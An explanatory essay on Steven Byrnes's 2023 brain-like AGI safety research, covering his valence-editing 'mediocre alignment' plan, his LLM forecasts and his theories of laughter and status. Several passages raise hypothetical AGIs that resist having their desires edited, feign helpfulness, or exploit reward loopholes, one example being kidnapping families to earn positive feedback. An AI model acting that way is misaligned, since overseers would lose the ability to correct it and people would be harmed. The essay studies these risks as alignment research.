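# Steven Byrnes's Brain-Like AGI Safety Research in 2023, the Year Without an Annual Review

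## The missing 2023 review and the research it would have covered

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how to make AI safe if it learns and decides the way the human brain does. He has published yearly reviews of this research for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, but not for 2023. The first came out at the end of 2022. In the second, *My AGI safety research*, published on 31 December 2024, Byrnes (2024) linked to the 2022 review and added, "I guess I skipped it last year." The third, from the end of 2025, linked only to the reviews for 2024 and 2022. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December 2026, Byrnes (2026) listed the earlier reviews as 2025, 2024 and 2022. An account of his research in 2023 therefore has to rely on his posts from that year, the plans he wrote just before it, and what he said about it later.

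Byrnes trained as a physicist, lives in Boston and mainly studies the brain's algorithms. He began blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, and the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has supported his research since August 2022.

### Brain-like AGI

The research concerns brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which nobody has built. It would be an AGI that uses the same main principles of learning and decision as the human brain. Byrnes uses "AGI" more strictly than many others do, to mean a system that could figure things out and run projects by itself. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, gave the example of writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without any human intervention.

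Byrnes thinks those principles are a version of model-based reinforcement learning (RL) that nobody has yet worked out. A model-based RL system learns how its world behaves, uses that knowledge to predict the results of possible plans, and favors the plans it expects to bring reward. A reward function determines how much reward the learner gets at each moment. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022) compares the brain more exactly to "actor-critic" systems, in which one part of the learner picks what to do and another learns to estimate how well things are going.

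On this account, the reward function in people makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes went much further and traced every human desire, including the wish for justice, directly or indirectly to the reward function. Programmers who build a brain-like AGI will be able to write any reward function they like into its code. Nobody knows what a good choice would be, and Byrnes expects a bad one to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to whether people live or die.

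Byrnes thinks developers will not find a suitable reward function by trial and error. Today they try one, look at what the system does, switch it off if it misbehaves, and try another. That works as long as people can still switch the system off. In his 2024 review, Byrnes hopes that developers who notice the problem in time will find workable ideas in the published literature, and he is trying to write that literature.

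Byrnes gives two reasons for not working on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. First, he expects LLM-style training to level off short of AGI, and in the 2026 review he still described the brain's learning algorithm as different from LLMs and more powerful. Second, since nobody can be sure what kind of algorithm will reach AGI, some people should prepare for each kind, and very few are preparing for the brain-like kind. Someone who rejects his forecast about LLMs can still accept the second reason, though it is weaker the more confident they are that LLMs will reach AGI first.

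### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2022) divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch. Those that do form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its adjustable parameters start out random, so its outputs are useless at first (they might make a newborn animal twitch). Training signals then tune the parameters over a lifetime.

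The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to the dull, specific rules in corporate tax software. One rule produces goosebumps in response to cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. The Steering Subsystem also sends the reward signals that train the rest of the brain. Byrnes uses this to explain why two fairly similar cortexes end up doing different things. A human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the fall.

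Each subsystem processes the senses separately. A mouse, for example, flees from an expanding dark blob overhead, because the blob is often a bird. Evolution could not have wired that escape reflex to the mouse's visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will store the pattern for "bird". The reflex therefore needs its own crude detector in the brainstem.

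Byrnes supports the division by pointing to the telencephalon, a region that largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum. It takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Those figures fit the idea that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system, but they do not show that the system starts out blank. By Byrnes's account, the psychologist Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists would reject that claim, since they think evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his side. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a writer who had proposed a related theory of the brain's training signals in 2016 praised the two-part picture as a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. The dispute matters because the puzzle at the center of Byrnes's work arises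 only if the cortex begins without concepts.

### The symbol grounding problem

Social instincts are the innate reactions and drives behind compassion, spite, the wish to be liked and similar motives. Byrnes places them in the Steering Subsystem, along with hunger and pain. As part of the case for this, he notes that if the game-playing program MuZero received a reward of zero for everything, it would produce random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. Other evidence comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. Byrnes is extrapolating from rodents to people, which he acknowledges by writing that he expects the same to hold for humans.

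If he is right, everything a person knows about other people is stored in the cortex as unlabeled learned entries, like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. You may feel a rush of pleasure, but you might have felt something quite different if Jun had said that Fang thinks so. An innate circuit has to produce both reactions, even though the two pieces of news consist of much the same kind of data. The circuit could at best use the location of activity in the cortex to distinguish sound from sight, not Xiu from Fang. Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how innate circuits can respond to the right learned concepts when those concepts carry no labels.

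Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, ruled out two quick answers. The first is that the genome wires the right neurons to the right instinct, which it cannot do for the same reason that it cannot wire the mouse's visual cortex to its legs. The second is that the brain learns the connection. This is not enough because learning requires a signal that indicates when the answer is right, and it leaves the source of that signal unexplained.

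Byrnes worked through an easier case to show what a full answer might look like. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a nearby object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. In Byrnes's sketch, a crude detector in the gosling's midbrain fires at anything roughly mother-like, which can include boots and boxes. Each time it fires, it trains a predictor in the Learning Subsystem to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training stops when the critical period ends, and the predictor keeps its settings for life. Its output travels along a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem, where an innate circuit can reward the gosling for staying close to the object. This gives the learned concept "this particular goose" a label that innate circuits can use. Byrnes offered the sketch as practice and had not read the imprinting literature closely enough to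 say whether it is true. It also depends on a visible cue, which is absent from Jun's news about Xiu.

### Two routes to alignment

Since 2022, Byrnes has had two broad ideas for what developers should do about the danger of a wrong reward function. He named them "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI" in *Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2022).

On the controlled route, developers decide what they want the AGI to want and try to give it that desire more or less directly. The desire could be to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or to do what its supervisor asks. Byrnes wrote up a specific plan of this kind in 2023. On the social-instinct route, developers work out which innate drives lead people to behave kindly and put an edited version of those drives into the reward function, leaving out any that would produce schadenfreude or a lust for power. They do not choose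 the final goals, and rely instead on what they know about how drives develop into adult goals.

Byrnes argued for working on both approaches because they can support each other and nobody knows whether either is feasible. He was somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because kind people exist and nature offers no example of a controlled AGI. But he also noted that an AGI would differ from every human who has ever lived, if only because it would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community. The good behavior of some people therefore does not guarantee that an AGI would behave well. Developers would need to understand in detail how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and nobody yet does. Nor would a good upbringing be enough, since people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results.

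### Where the work stood at the end of 2022

Byrnes first set out most of these ideas in full in early 2022. In late 2021, he had been writing a technical post when he realized that it relied on many beliefs and terms that nobody else would understand. The background section he added grew into the 15 posts of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which took nearly all his working time until May. He did little research in late spring and summer because of a backlog of small tasks, COVID in the family, two conferences and the move to Astera. He estimated that for the rest of the year he spent 45% of his time on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach.

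Byrnes's main project was to find out how human social instincts work, down to the circuits. His modest argument for it was that he hopes researchers will one day be able to predict what an AGI will want as an adult from its reward function and training environment, and they would need real examples to test their theories. We can already observe the goals of adult humans, so knowing their innate drives would help make humans one such example. His bolder argument was that AGI developers might borrow from human social instincts. He warned against copying them wholesale, because some are nasty and because human-like drives need not produce human-like goals in an environment very different from a human's.

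In the comments, one reader raised the good objection to the bolder argument that human kindness seems to fade as others become less like us. People feel a lot for other humans, less for apes, even less for the mammals they farm by the billions, and nothing for microbes. If the underlying rule is "be nice to others in proportion to how similar they are to you", an AGI with human instincts would be kind to other AGIs and care as little about us as we do about microbes.

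Byrnes doubted that kindness depends on similarity. Dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, and people warm to elephants, probably because of their faces and the way they move. He guessed that the brainstem uses simple innate detectors to decide what counts as "someone". The human face detector, as far as researchers can tell, mostly looks for three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. An engineer could replace such a detector with an ordinary image classifier trained to recognize anything, so that the AGI found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

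That is a fair answer to the objection as the reader put it, but it is incomplete. A face detector can register that a person is present but not that Xiu, who is somewhere else, thinks well of you, and a great deal of human concern is for people who are out of sight. How far an engineer could redirect that kind of concern depends on how the brain solves the symbol grounding problem, which Byrnes did not yet know. He also worried that adult social emotions might develop only after vast amounts of live conversation with people, which would make training slow and expensive, and that they might come as a package, so that removing envy would damage the rest.

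Another reader asked whether publishing the results could do harm, for instance by making AI more socially skilled. Byrnes thought not, because high-functioning sociopaths lack many of the usual social instincts and can still be very good at handling people. This suggested to him that the instincts supply motives rather than abilities.

His method had four steps:

- (A) think up plausible theories of how social instincts might work, ideally as pseudocode;
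- (B) read the research on the relevant parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem;
- (C) try to match the theories to the research, and repeat;
- (D) if several theories survive, work out which experiments would decide between them and get someone to run them.

In the second half of 2022 he had worked almost entirely on B, reading up on the hypothalamus, the amygdala and neighboring areas, and tidying up his general picture of how the brain does model-based RL. On the question of how social instincts work, his answer was "I still don't know." He suspected that D might be impossible, because human instincts may differ from rats' in important ways and nobody can run the necessary experiments on people. Even then, he thought a few plausible theories would be much better than none.

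For 2023 he planned to divide his time about as before, but to shift the main project from reading toward A and C. He set no deadlines and promised no particular result, so the fairest way to judge the year is by whether he made that shift and whether it produced even one theory of a specific social instinct.

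## Work in 2023 on aligning a brain-like AI

Byrnes's most concrete proposal of 2023 follows the controlled route, in which developers choose an AGI's desires directly. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, described what he would try if someone published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI tomorrow. The March post retold part of his 2022 series in simpler form. He was spending most of his research time on social instincts instead, and hoped that work would lead to a better plan.

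### How the plan would work

Byrnes started with a thought experiment. Suppose the person you admire most tells you that the moon is the best thing there is, and you are impressionable enough to be converted. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission, and strongly object to a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon. You wouldn't need to be taught each of these attitudes separately, because your brain would now rate the concept of the moon much more highly, making thoughts that include it more attractive.

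Byrnes uses the term "valence" for the brain's rating of how good or bad the current thought is. In his account, roughly, the cortex produces thoughts and the basal ganglia rate them. A brain-like AGI would have counterparts to both, and programmers could edit the ratings directly.

To do this, developers would first train the AGI in the ordinary way until it had a basic understanding of the world. If it had seen a lot of human language, it would have learned the concept of human flourishing, because it would need the concept to understand people who use the phrase. But the concept would be an unlabeled pattern of neural activity, so the developers would have to find it. They could show the AGI videos and record which of its neurons fire when someone says "human flourishing". To check that they had the right pattern, they would study when else those neurons fire and what they connect to.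 They would then edit the value function, the part of the AGI that estimates how good each thought is, to give that pattern an extremely high value. Byrnes suggested they might also set the value of everything else to zero.

The AGI's planning should then favor human flourishing, because a plan is a kind of thought, and in Byrnes's simplified model the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. The weights depend on which aspects of the thought the AGI is attending to.

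In an example with invented numbers, an AGI is deciding whether to sell a video game or open a clinic, and it values profit at 6 and human flourishing at 1. Its thought about the game is 90% about profit and 10% about flourishing, while its thought about the clinic is 20% about profit and 80% about flourishing. The developers then change the value of flourishing to 100 and that of profit to 0.

| Plan | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
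|---|---|---|
| Sell the game | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Open the clinic | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80 |

The AGI now prefers the clinic, although its beliefs about games and clinics have not changed. However, the scores measure how strongly each plan activates the concept, not how much good the plan does.

A weighted average also cannot explain why a moon-lover would hate the supervillain's plan to blow up the moon, since the thought of that plan still includes the moon. Byrnes guessed that this thought has two stages, first with the moon and then without it, and that the brain gives the loss a negative value. He hoped that an AGI would object to the end of human flourishing for the same reason.

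Byrnes used human flourishing only as an example and left open what the best target would be. One obvious alternative is "I am being helpful", but that concept would be much harder to find. The developers would have to record the AGI's activity while it was being sincerely helpful, but they could not tell from its behavior whether it was sincere or pretending.

### What Byrnes meant by "mediocre"

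Byrnes had no strong reason to believe that the plan would work or that it would fail. He defined success as a future much better than today's world, and said he had no plan for reaching the best possible one. He was still more optimistic than some of his colleagues. He understood the AI safety researcher Nate Soares to put the chance that developers would get nowhere near their intended goal at 90% or more.

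Much of the post lists things that could go wrong. The neurons the developers find might stand for "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video". The AGI would also have to learn that the real world is real and videos are not, which might require training it in a robot body and put its developers at a disadvantage against competitors. The developers also have to make the edit after the AGI understands the concept but before it is willing and able to resist.

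Setting every other value to zero causes a further problem, because an AGI that puts no value on recharging its batteries might neglect to do it. Byrnes therefore suggested letting habits regain value when they contribute to flourishing. But the AGI's code would not distinguish between means and ends, so after reflection the AGI might decide to pursue the habits at the expense of flourishing. He hoped that flourishing would keep the highest value, because a habit gets only part of the value of whatever it serves.

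Byrnes was more confident that the AGI would not deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge the plan to deceive itself by its current values and reject it. In the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment*, one reader replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time. For example, some people who value peace and harmony avoid every argument, which makes their conflicts harder to solve. If you point this out, they judge your advice by the same shallow idea of harmony and reject it. This is a good objection, because the mechanism Byrnes relied on to protect a good value would protect a badly aimed one just as well.

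In November 2023, *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* named the plan as one of two that stood out as specific and practical. The post argued that the plan deserved more attention, but conceded that plenty could go wrong.

### Why Byrnes became more pessimistic

The 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* calls the proposal "Plan Type 1", and Byrnes doubts that its problems can be solved. The plan seems to conflict with the fact that an AGI keeps learning, meets circumstances unlike those of its training, and has to extend its concepts to new cases. He is also unnerved that the AGI's motivation would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

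*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) explains the clash in more detail. A brain-like AGI has two learning processes. One updates its beliefs, as when you learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates its desires, as when you try a new activity, enjoy it and want to do it again. Over time, the second process "sculpts" the AGI's desires to match the reward function more closely.

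Too much sculpting is dangerous because any reward function that programmers can write has loopholes. If the function rewards positive feedback from people, the AGI may learn to get that feedback by kidnapping their families. Developers could avoid this by stopping or limiting updates to the AGI's desires, as they would in the mediocre plan after inserting the desire for human flourishing. But then nothing would correct the desire when the concept behind it changes.

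Byrnes had long thought of the two routes as separate, but in this post he put them on one spectrum. The mediocre plan is at the extreme under-sculpted end. Human social instincts are further along because they allow some updates and block others. Byrnes says people learn compassion when others are physically present and do not unlearn it when others are away. The spectrum clarifies the choice but does not make it easier, and in the 2025 review Byrnes wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

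Byrnes's best argument against the mediocre plan is that "human flourishing" seems more reliable to us than it would be for an AGI. The phrase is largely a synonym for "good". When you ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, you imagine it from different angles and notice how you feel about it, so your answer depends largely on your innate reactions. An AGI without those reactions would have only a bundle of associations, only some of which would fit the new case. It might form a preference almost at random, or it might build new concepts that initially have no value to it and become indifferent to people.

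One commenter doubted that an AGI would be so helpless, because models like Claude Opus already use intuitions from their training to reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also argued that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes had partly anticipated the first point, noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a futuristic scenario may be quite familiar to an LLM. The point about slavery is harder to answer, because it suggests that innate reactions are a poor guide to new cases for humans as well. Byrnes expects failures of this kind to be blatant, but admitted that this was "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

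### The forecast about LLMs

This work matters most if LLMs do not reach AGI first. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, published on 27 April, Byrnes (2023) predicted that LLMs would level off before becoming "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. He gave no reasons, because he feared that correct ideas about what LLMs lack would help someone build the missing piece.

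He did not find the forecast reassuring. He was fairly sure that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023 and thought 2024 unlikely too, but he was less certain about each later year. He wrote that ten or twenty years was more than enough time for researchers to invent and refine a different kind of AI. He also expected that better algorithms could produce transformative AI with no more computing power than GPT-4 used, and perhaps much less. This made him skeptical of the proposed pause on giant AI experiments, because researchers who could not build larger models might put more effort into better algorithms.

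In a footnote, Byrnes assumed that LLMs were so far ahead of other approaches that they would either plateau soon or reach AGI first. By December 2026 neither had happened. LLM-based systems had kept improving, had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Byrnes explains what he means by AGI with the example of an AI that founds a company and builds it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, and no LLM was known to have done that.

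In June 2026, Byrnes added an update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, standing by the post but apologizing for the word "plateau". He corrected his claim to say that LLMs may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential for transformative AI. He compared them to chess engines, which also keep getting better but are not going to take over the world.

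This is close to what he meant in 2023, but it is harder to test than a prediction that progress will soon stop, which can be proved wrong within a few years. However much LLMs achieve, Byrnes could still maintain that something will always be missing, unless he says in advance what they will be unable to do, which he has said he finds tricky. He is confident that future LLMs could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He is less confident in ruling out that they could wipe out humanity but then fail to survive on their own, and he wants many more people to work on that risk.

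The definition of AGI matters here too. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short FAQ, Byrnes said that ChatGPT was definitely not the kind of system he meant. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported on a commentary in *Nature* in which two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist set a lower bar, arguing that by reasonable standards some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. The disagreement could be about the word rather than the systems' abilities. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks "AGI" had stopped being a useful term by 2022. A more useful test of Byrnes's forecast is whether LLMs can do the particular things he says they cannot.

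### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Byrnes did give one reason for the 2023 forecast in a comment on it. He believed that AI needs RL to reach dangerous levels of ability. LLMs at the time learned mainly by imitation, predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing. Companies have since added a lot of RL, in which a model attempts problems whose answers can be checked automatically and is rewarded when it succeeds. This fits his view that imitation was not enough, but LLMs may now have the ingredient he thought they lacked.

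Byrnes published four posts about AGI and LLMs between 20 and 27 July 2026. One of them, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), argues that RL still contributes far less than imitation. He estimated that even if RL used half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns. He also pointed out that models still reason in mostly readable language, which imitation would produce, whereas extensive RL would tend to make the reasoning unreadable. He cited experiments from 2025 in which models without this RL could usually solve the same problems as models with it if they had about 1,000 tries, but warned that those experiments were out of date and had not used the best models.

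Commenters objected that a small amount of information can matter a great deal. One reader asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their computing power on RL if it contributed so little. Byrnes then reworded a heading, which had said RL contributed far less to "capabilities" per hour of computing, to refer only to "information content". This was a concession, because the forecast is about capabilities.

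An example Byrnes gave in the same discussion shows why the difference matters. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will practically never solve the problem. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a genuinely new way of solving the problem, and he has a point, since the model could already take each step. But the improvement matters to anyone who wants to know what LLMs will be able to do.

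Another commenter said that discoveries in mathematics often come from a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small steps. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human knowledge in 72 hours of training, and he argued that RL had done nothing like this for LLMs. Mathematicians could quickly understand an LLM's result on the unit distance conjecture using concepts they already had, while a teenager needs years of study to understand advanced number theory. Even if Byrnes is right, LLMs could keep solving famous problems for a long time without having to invent a new field.

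### Continual learning

Byrnes's other main argument is that LLMs cannot keep learning the way people do. An LLM's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training, so anything new has to fit into its context window, the text it can read while it works. *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) considers an AI that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The observer might learn to play well, but to imitate the learning itself, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the other program's weights while its own weights stayed fixed.

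In the comments, Byrnes proposed training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it to build on them. He strongly predicted that it would fail. A person who studies the books for weeks changes her brain, so sentences that were gibberish begin to make sense. The LLM would read the books and any notes it had made "with fresh eyes" each time it produced a word, and would have only a limited number of processing layers in which to get from matrices to eigenvectors.

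One commenter agreed that current LLMs would fail this test but thought that later ones might pass, because RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading and to try a different explanation when one did not help. The same commenter argued that LLMs might not need this ability to automate AI research, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left to find. Another suggestion was to keep updating the weights by training the model on its own work. Byrnes believes this will not work either, but he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell.

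Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. If an LLM passed it, that would seriously undermine Byrnes's argument, so the experiment would test his view much better than another benchmark. A failure wouldn't settle whether LLMs can do AI research with the concepts they already have. In the comments on the 2023 plan, one reader feared that the first impressive thing LLMs would do is develop other, misaligned kinds of AGI, perhaps based on model-based RL. In that case Byrnes could be right that LLMs never become AGI themselves, but there would still be less time to find something better than the mediocre plan.

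## Work in 2023 on social instincts, and where it stalled

Byrnes hoped to find something better than the mediocre plan by working out how the brain produces social instincts. The most complete theory of an innate reaction he published in 2023 was about laughter, which he regarded as an easy warm-up for harder cases.

### The laughter theory

In *A Theory of Laughter* (Byrnes, 2023), published on 23 August, he looked for a rule that would fit when people laugh, why laughter evolved and what innate brain circuits can compute. To explain why laughter evolved, he adopted an old idea that it is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals practice for real fights by play-fighting, but a play-fight looks so much like a real one that it could turn into one by accident. A signal that means "I'm only playing" makes this less likely. Rats also have a play signal, an ultrasonic chirp they make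 when they play-fight or when researchers tickle them.

For the brain part, Byrnes proposed a circuit in the Steering Subsystem, probably in the hypothalamus. It would make a person laugh when three conditions hold at once:

- (A) the hypothalamus and brainstem have some evidence of danger, such as the signals that speed up the heart;
- (B) they have stronger evidence of safety;
- (C) they have evidence that the person is in a social situation.

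Tickling fits the rule well. A hand on your neck triggers A, because the neck is easy to injure, and B comes from knowing the hand belongs to a friend. You can't tickle yourself for the same reason your own voice doesn't startle you. If the tickling becomes too intense, A overwhelms B and you push the hand away. In conversation, embarrassment, surprise or a broken taboo can trigger A. Byrnes included C because the laughter researcher Robert Provine found that people laugh 30 times more often in company than alone.

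In the comments on *A Theory of Laughter*, readers offered counterexamples. One described a pedestrian who forgets to look left and sees a car screech to a halt just in time. The story has surprise, arousal and relief, but it isn't funny. Byrnes replied that the pedestrian would stay on edge for minutes or hours, so A and B would never overlap. That is plausible, but he could answer almost any counterexample this way, because nobody can measure A and B directly. In the post, he had already imagined readers accusing him of special pleading and called the accusation "totally fair".

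An experiment could get around this problem. Byrnes had searched the research on rats for the laughter circuit without finding it. The leading candidate was a cluster of neurons called the parvafox nucleus, because destroying it had reduced rodents' laughter more than tenfold. But other studies suggested that this cluster controls defensive behavior, so destroying it might have removed condition A or damaged the real laughter circuit next to it. Byrnes proposed starting from a part of the midbrain that researchers had recently linked to laughter, tracing which neurons send signals to it, and studying what those neurons do. He thought a laboratory could do this with standard methods. When he revised the post in December 2024, he still didn't know where the circuit was.

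The revision removed condition C. A test reader with autism had told Byrnes that it did not match their experience. He later came to think that the innate signal for "I'm in a social situation" is especially likely to be absent in autistic people. If so, the original rule made the testable prediction that autistic people should never laugh, which is obviously false, as he wrote in the changelog of *A Theory of Laughter*.

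Byrnes did not think the laughter circuit would make an AGI safe, since an AGI with it might laugh while it killed everyone. He was more interested in compassion, friendship and the desire for status, and he expected the rule for status to be much more complicated. In August 2023 he had no plausible guess at how it worked in detail.

### How valence selects thoughts

Between 4 and 18 December 2023, Byrnes published the five posts of his Valence series, about the signal that all these drives would have to act on. He did not write another post on what valence means for AI alignment, because he considered the mediocre plan to have covered that.

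*[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (Byrnes, 2023) begins with the thought "I could open the window right now". If its valence is positive, the thought stays in your mind and you probably get up and open the window. If it's negative, your brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compared this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a random new direction. He guessed that valence in humans descends from a similar signal in tiny worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

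Valence differs from pleasure. Walking upstairs to get a sweater isn't enjoyable, but you do it because the thought includes being warm. Byrnes defined valence so that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence, and he said this should feel almost tautological. His claim that a single signal in the brain plays this role, however, could be false. One reader who had spent a career studying dopamine had reached much the same view, but warned that the evidence did not firmly establish that dopamine carries the signal.

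A thought can get its valence in two ways. An innate drive can set it directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain uses a guess based on experience. When one thought often leads to another, the brain shifts its guess for the first toward the valence of the second. For example, if you often find that someone has liked your post when you open Twitter, opening Twitter becomes appealing.

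Byrnes illustrates this with the example of going to the gym. "I'll keep my New Year's resolution" is an appealing thought, while "I'll go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" is not. Valence belongs to these thoughts rather than to the gym itself, so whether you go depends on which thought is in your mind and how strong its valence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first thought has a valence of 6 and the second −4, and that whenever one leads to the other, the valence of the thought you started from moves a tenth of the way toward the other's. When the resolution reminds you of the noise, the resolution's valence falls from 6 to 5. When the noise then reminds you of the resolution, the noise's valence rises from −4 to −3.1. If you keep going back and forth, the resolution becomes less inspiring and the noise less off-putting.

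### Desires and motivated beliefs

This account also suggests why people announce good intentions and then fail to act on them. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023) points out that when you tell a friend about a resolution, you are choosing to say the words. You are thinking about how the friend will see you, and the unpleasant part is still far off. Byrnes therefore separates people's values, roughly what they say when asked, from their desires, which have more influence on what they do. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also dislike wanting it.

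The same mechanism distorts beliefs. The thought "I'll probably give up by February" is unpleasant, so the brain tends to drop it before you have planned how to avoid giving up. Byrnes discussed this kind of motivated reasoning in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023). Anxious people, however, keep returning to thoughts they badly want to avoid, which he explained by a different mechanism, involuntary attention, that holds such thoughts in place. He also argued that the brain uses valence as one of the features for sorting things into concepts. This makes it hard to describe something without also judging it, and it contributes to the halo effect, in which liking one thing about a person makes you think well of the rest.

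The least secure part of the series is the rule behind the mediocre plan, which scores a thought by a weighted average of the valences of the concepts in it. Byrnes himself pointed out that the less a supporter of Israel likes Hamas, the more that person will like the idea of fighting Hamas, even though that idea includes a concept the person dislikes. He answered that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with positive valence.

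One reader objected that Byrnes had invented this concept afterward to save the rule and had given no reason to think a suitable concept would always exist. This is a strong objection, because a rule that allows a new concept for every exception can never be proved wrong. Byrnes agreed that the reader was entitled to be skeptical. He had deliberately left out his justification because he feared the details would help people build AGI. He added that the series hardly depended on the rule and that a weaker version that held only in some circumstances would probably be enough. That may be true of the series, but the mediocre plan depends on the rule much more.

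In June 2026, Byrnes limited the rule to the brain's learned guess, which innate drives can override. He now thinks an innate drive is almost always active when one person thinks about another. If so, the rule is of little use for explaining social feelings.

The series also left most of the original question open. Byrnes acknowledged in a comment that the series mostly treated innate drives as a single category. Only the fourth post suggested how a particular social drive might work.

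### A first guess at a social instinct

Byrnes published that post, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Social Status (deprecated)*, on 15 December 2023. He proposed that people have an innate drive for status, which makes it rewarding to believe that others think well of them. He later renamed it the "drive to feel liked / admired".

The alternative is that everyone learns from experience that being liked is useful. Byrnes rejected this because the desire to be liked starts early in life, appears reliably, and persists even when being liked brings no practical benefit. He also thought that high-functioning sociopaths, who may lack many social drives, are unusually willing to seek pity. Pity can get them favors, but it lowers their status.

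One reader argued that learning could explain most of this. Children depend on other people from birth, the reader said, so they have good reason to learn early what others think of them. Sociopaths often have traumatic childhoods and might learn different strategies. Byrnes had said he would be far more excited to learn that Taylor Swift thought fondly of him than that a random teenager did, and the reader pointed out that her attention could bring many benefits.

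The same reader reported feeling no emotions about status. Byrnes replied that innate drives vary in strength, as hunger does. In his account, if a thought contains X units of evidence that you have high status, your brain turns them into F × X units of valence, and this reader's F might be close to zero. The answer is reasonable, but it means no single person can be a counterexample. Byrnes added a better argument in May 2025. He thinks people want something either because an innate reward regularly follows it within about a second, or because they are consciously using it to get something else. People who enjoy being admired usually aren't thinking about the long-term benefits of admiration, so the remaining explanation is an innate reward.

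Byrnes guessed that the mechanism relied on a "transient empathetic simulation", a brief activation of your own feelings while you think about what someone else feels. Suppose you imagine that Tom is pleased when he thinks of you. Byrnes proposed that your brainstem then detects the trace of that imagined pleasure and makes your thought rewarding. In 2022 he had suspected that most social instincts work in some such way, but he had no good example. He now called this his first, adding "Or so I hope".

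This was progress on the first step of his method, thinking up plausible theories, but he had not yet written pseudocode for the drive or matched it to neurons, both of which he had tried to do for laughter. One reader objected that this left the symbol grounding problem unsolved, because an innate circuit could not distinguish "Tom is pleased with me" from any other thought. Byrnes answered that he hoped to prove the reader wrong with "a very detailed model of this in the near future".

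### Confusion about status

The post's more immediate problem was that Byrnes had tied the drive to a mistaken theory of status. He had defined a person's status by how people believe others generally feel when they think of that person. On this theory, Tom Hanks has high status because nearly everyone likes him and everyone knows it.

Another reader showed that how well liked someone is often doesn't match their status. Nearly everyone may like a humble, helpful student who has no special standing in the class. Many Republicans dislike Barack Obama but would still say he has high status. If a country's laws discriminate against a group, the group has low status even if most citizens have nothing against its members. You can also expect other people to like a couch without thinking it has high status.

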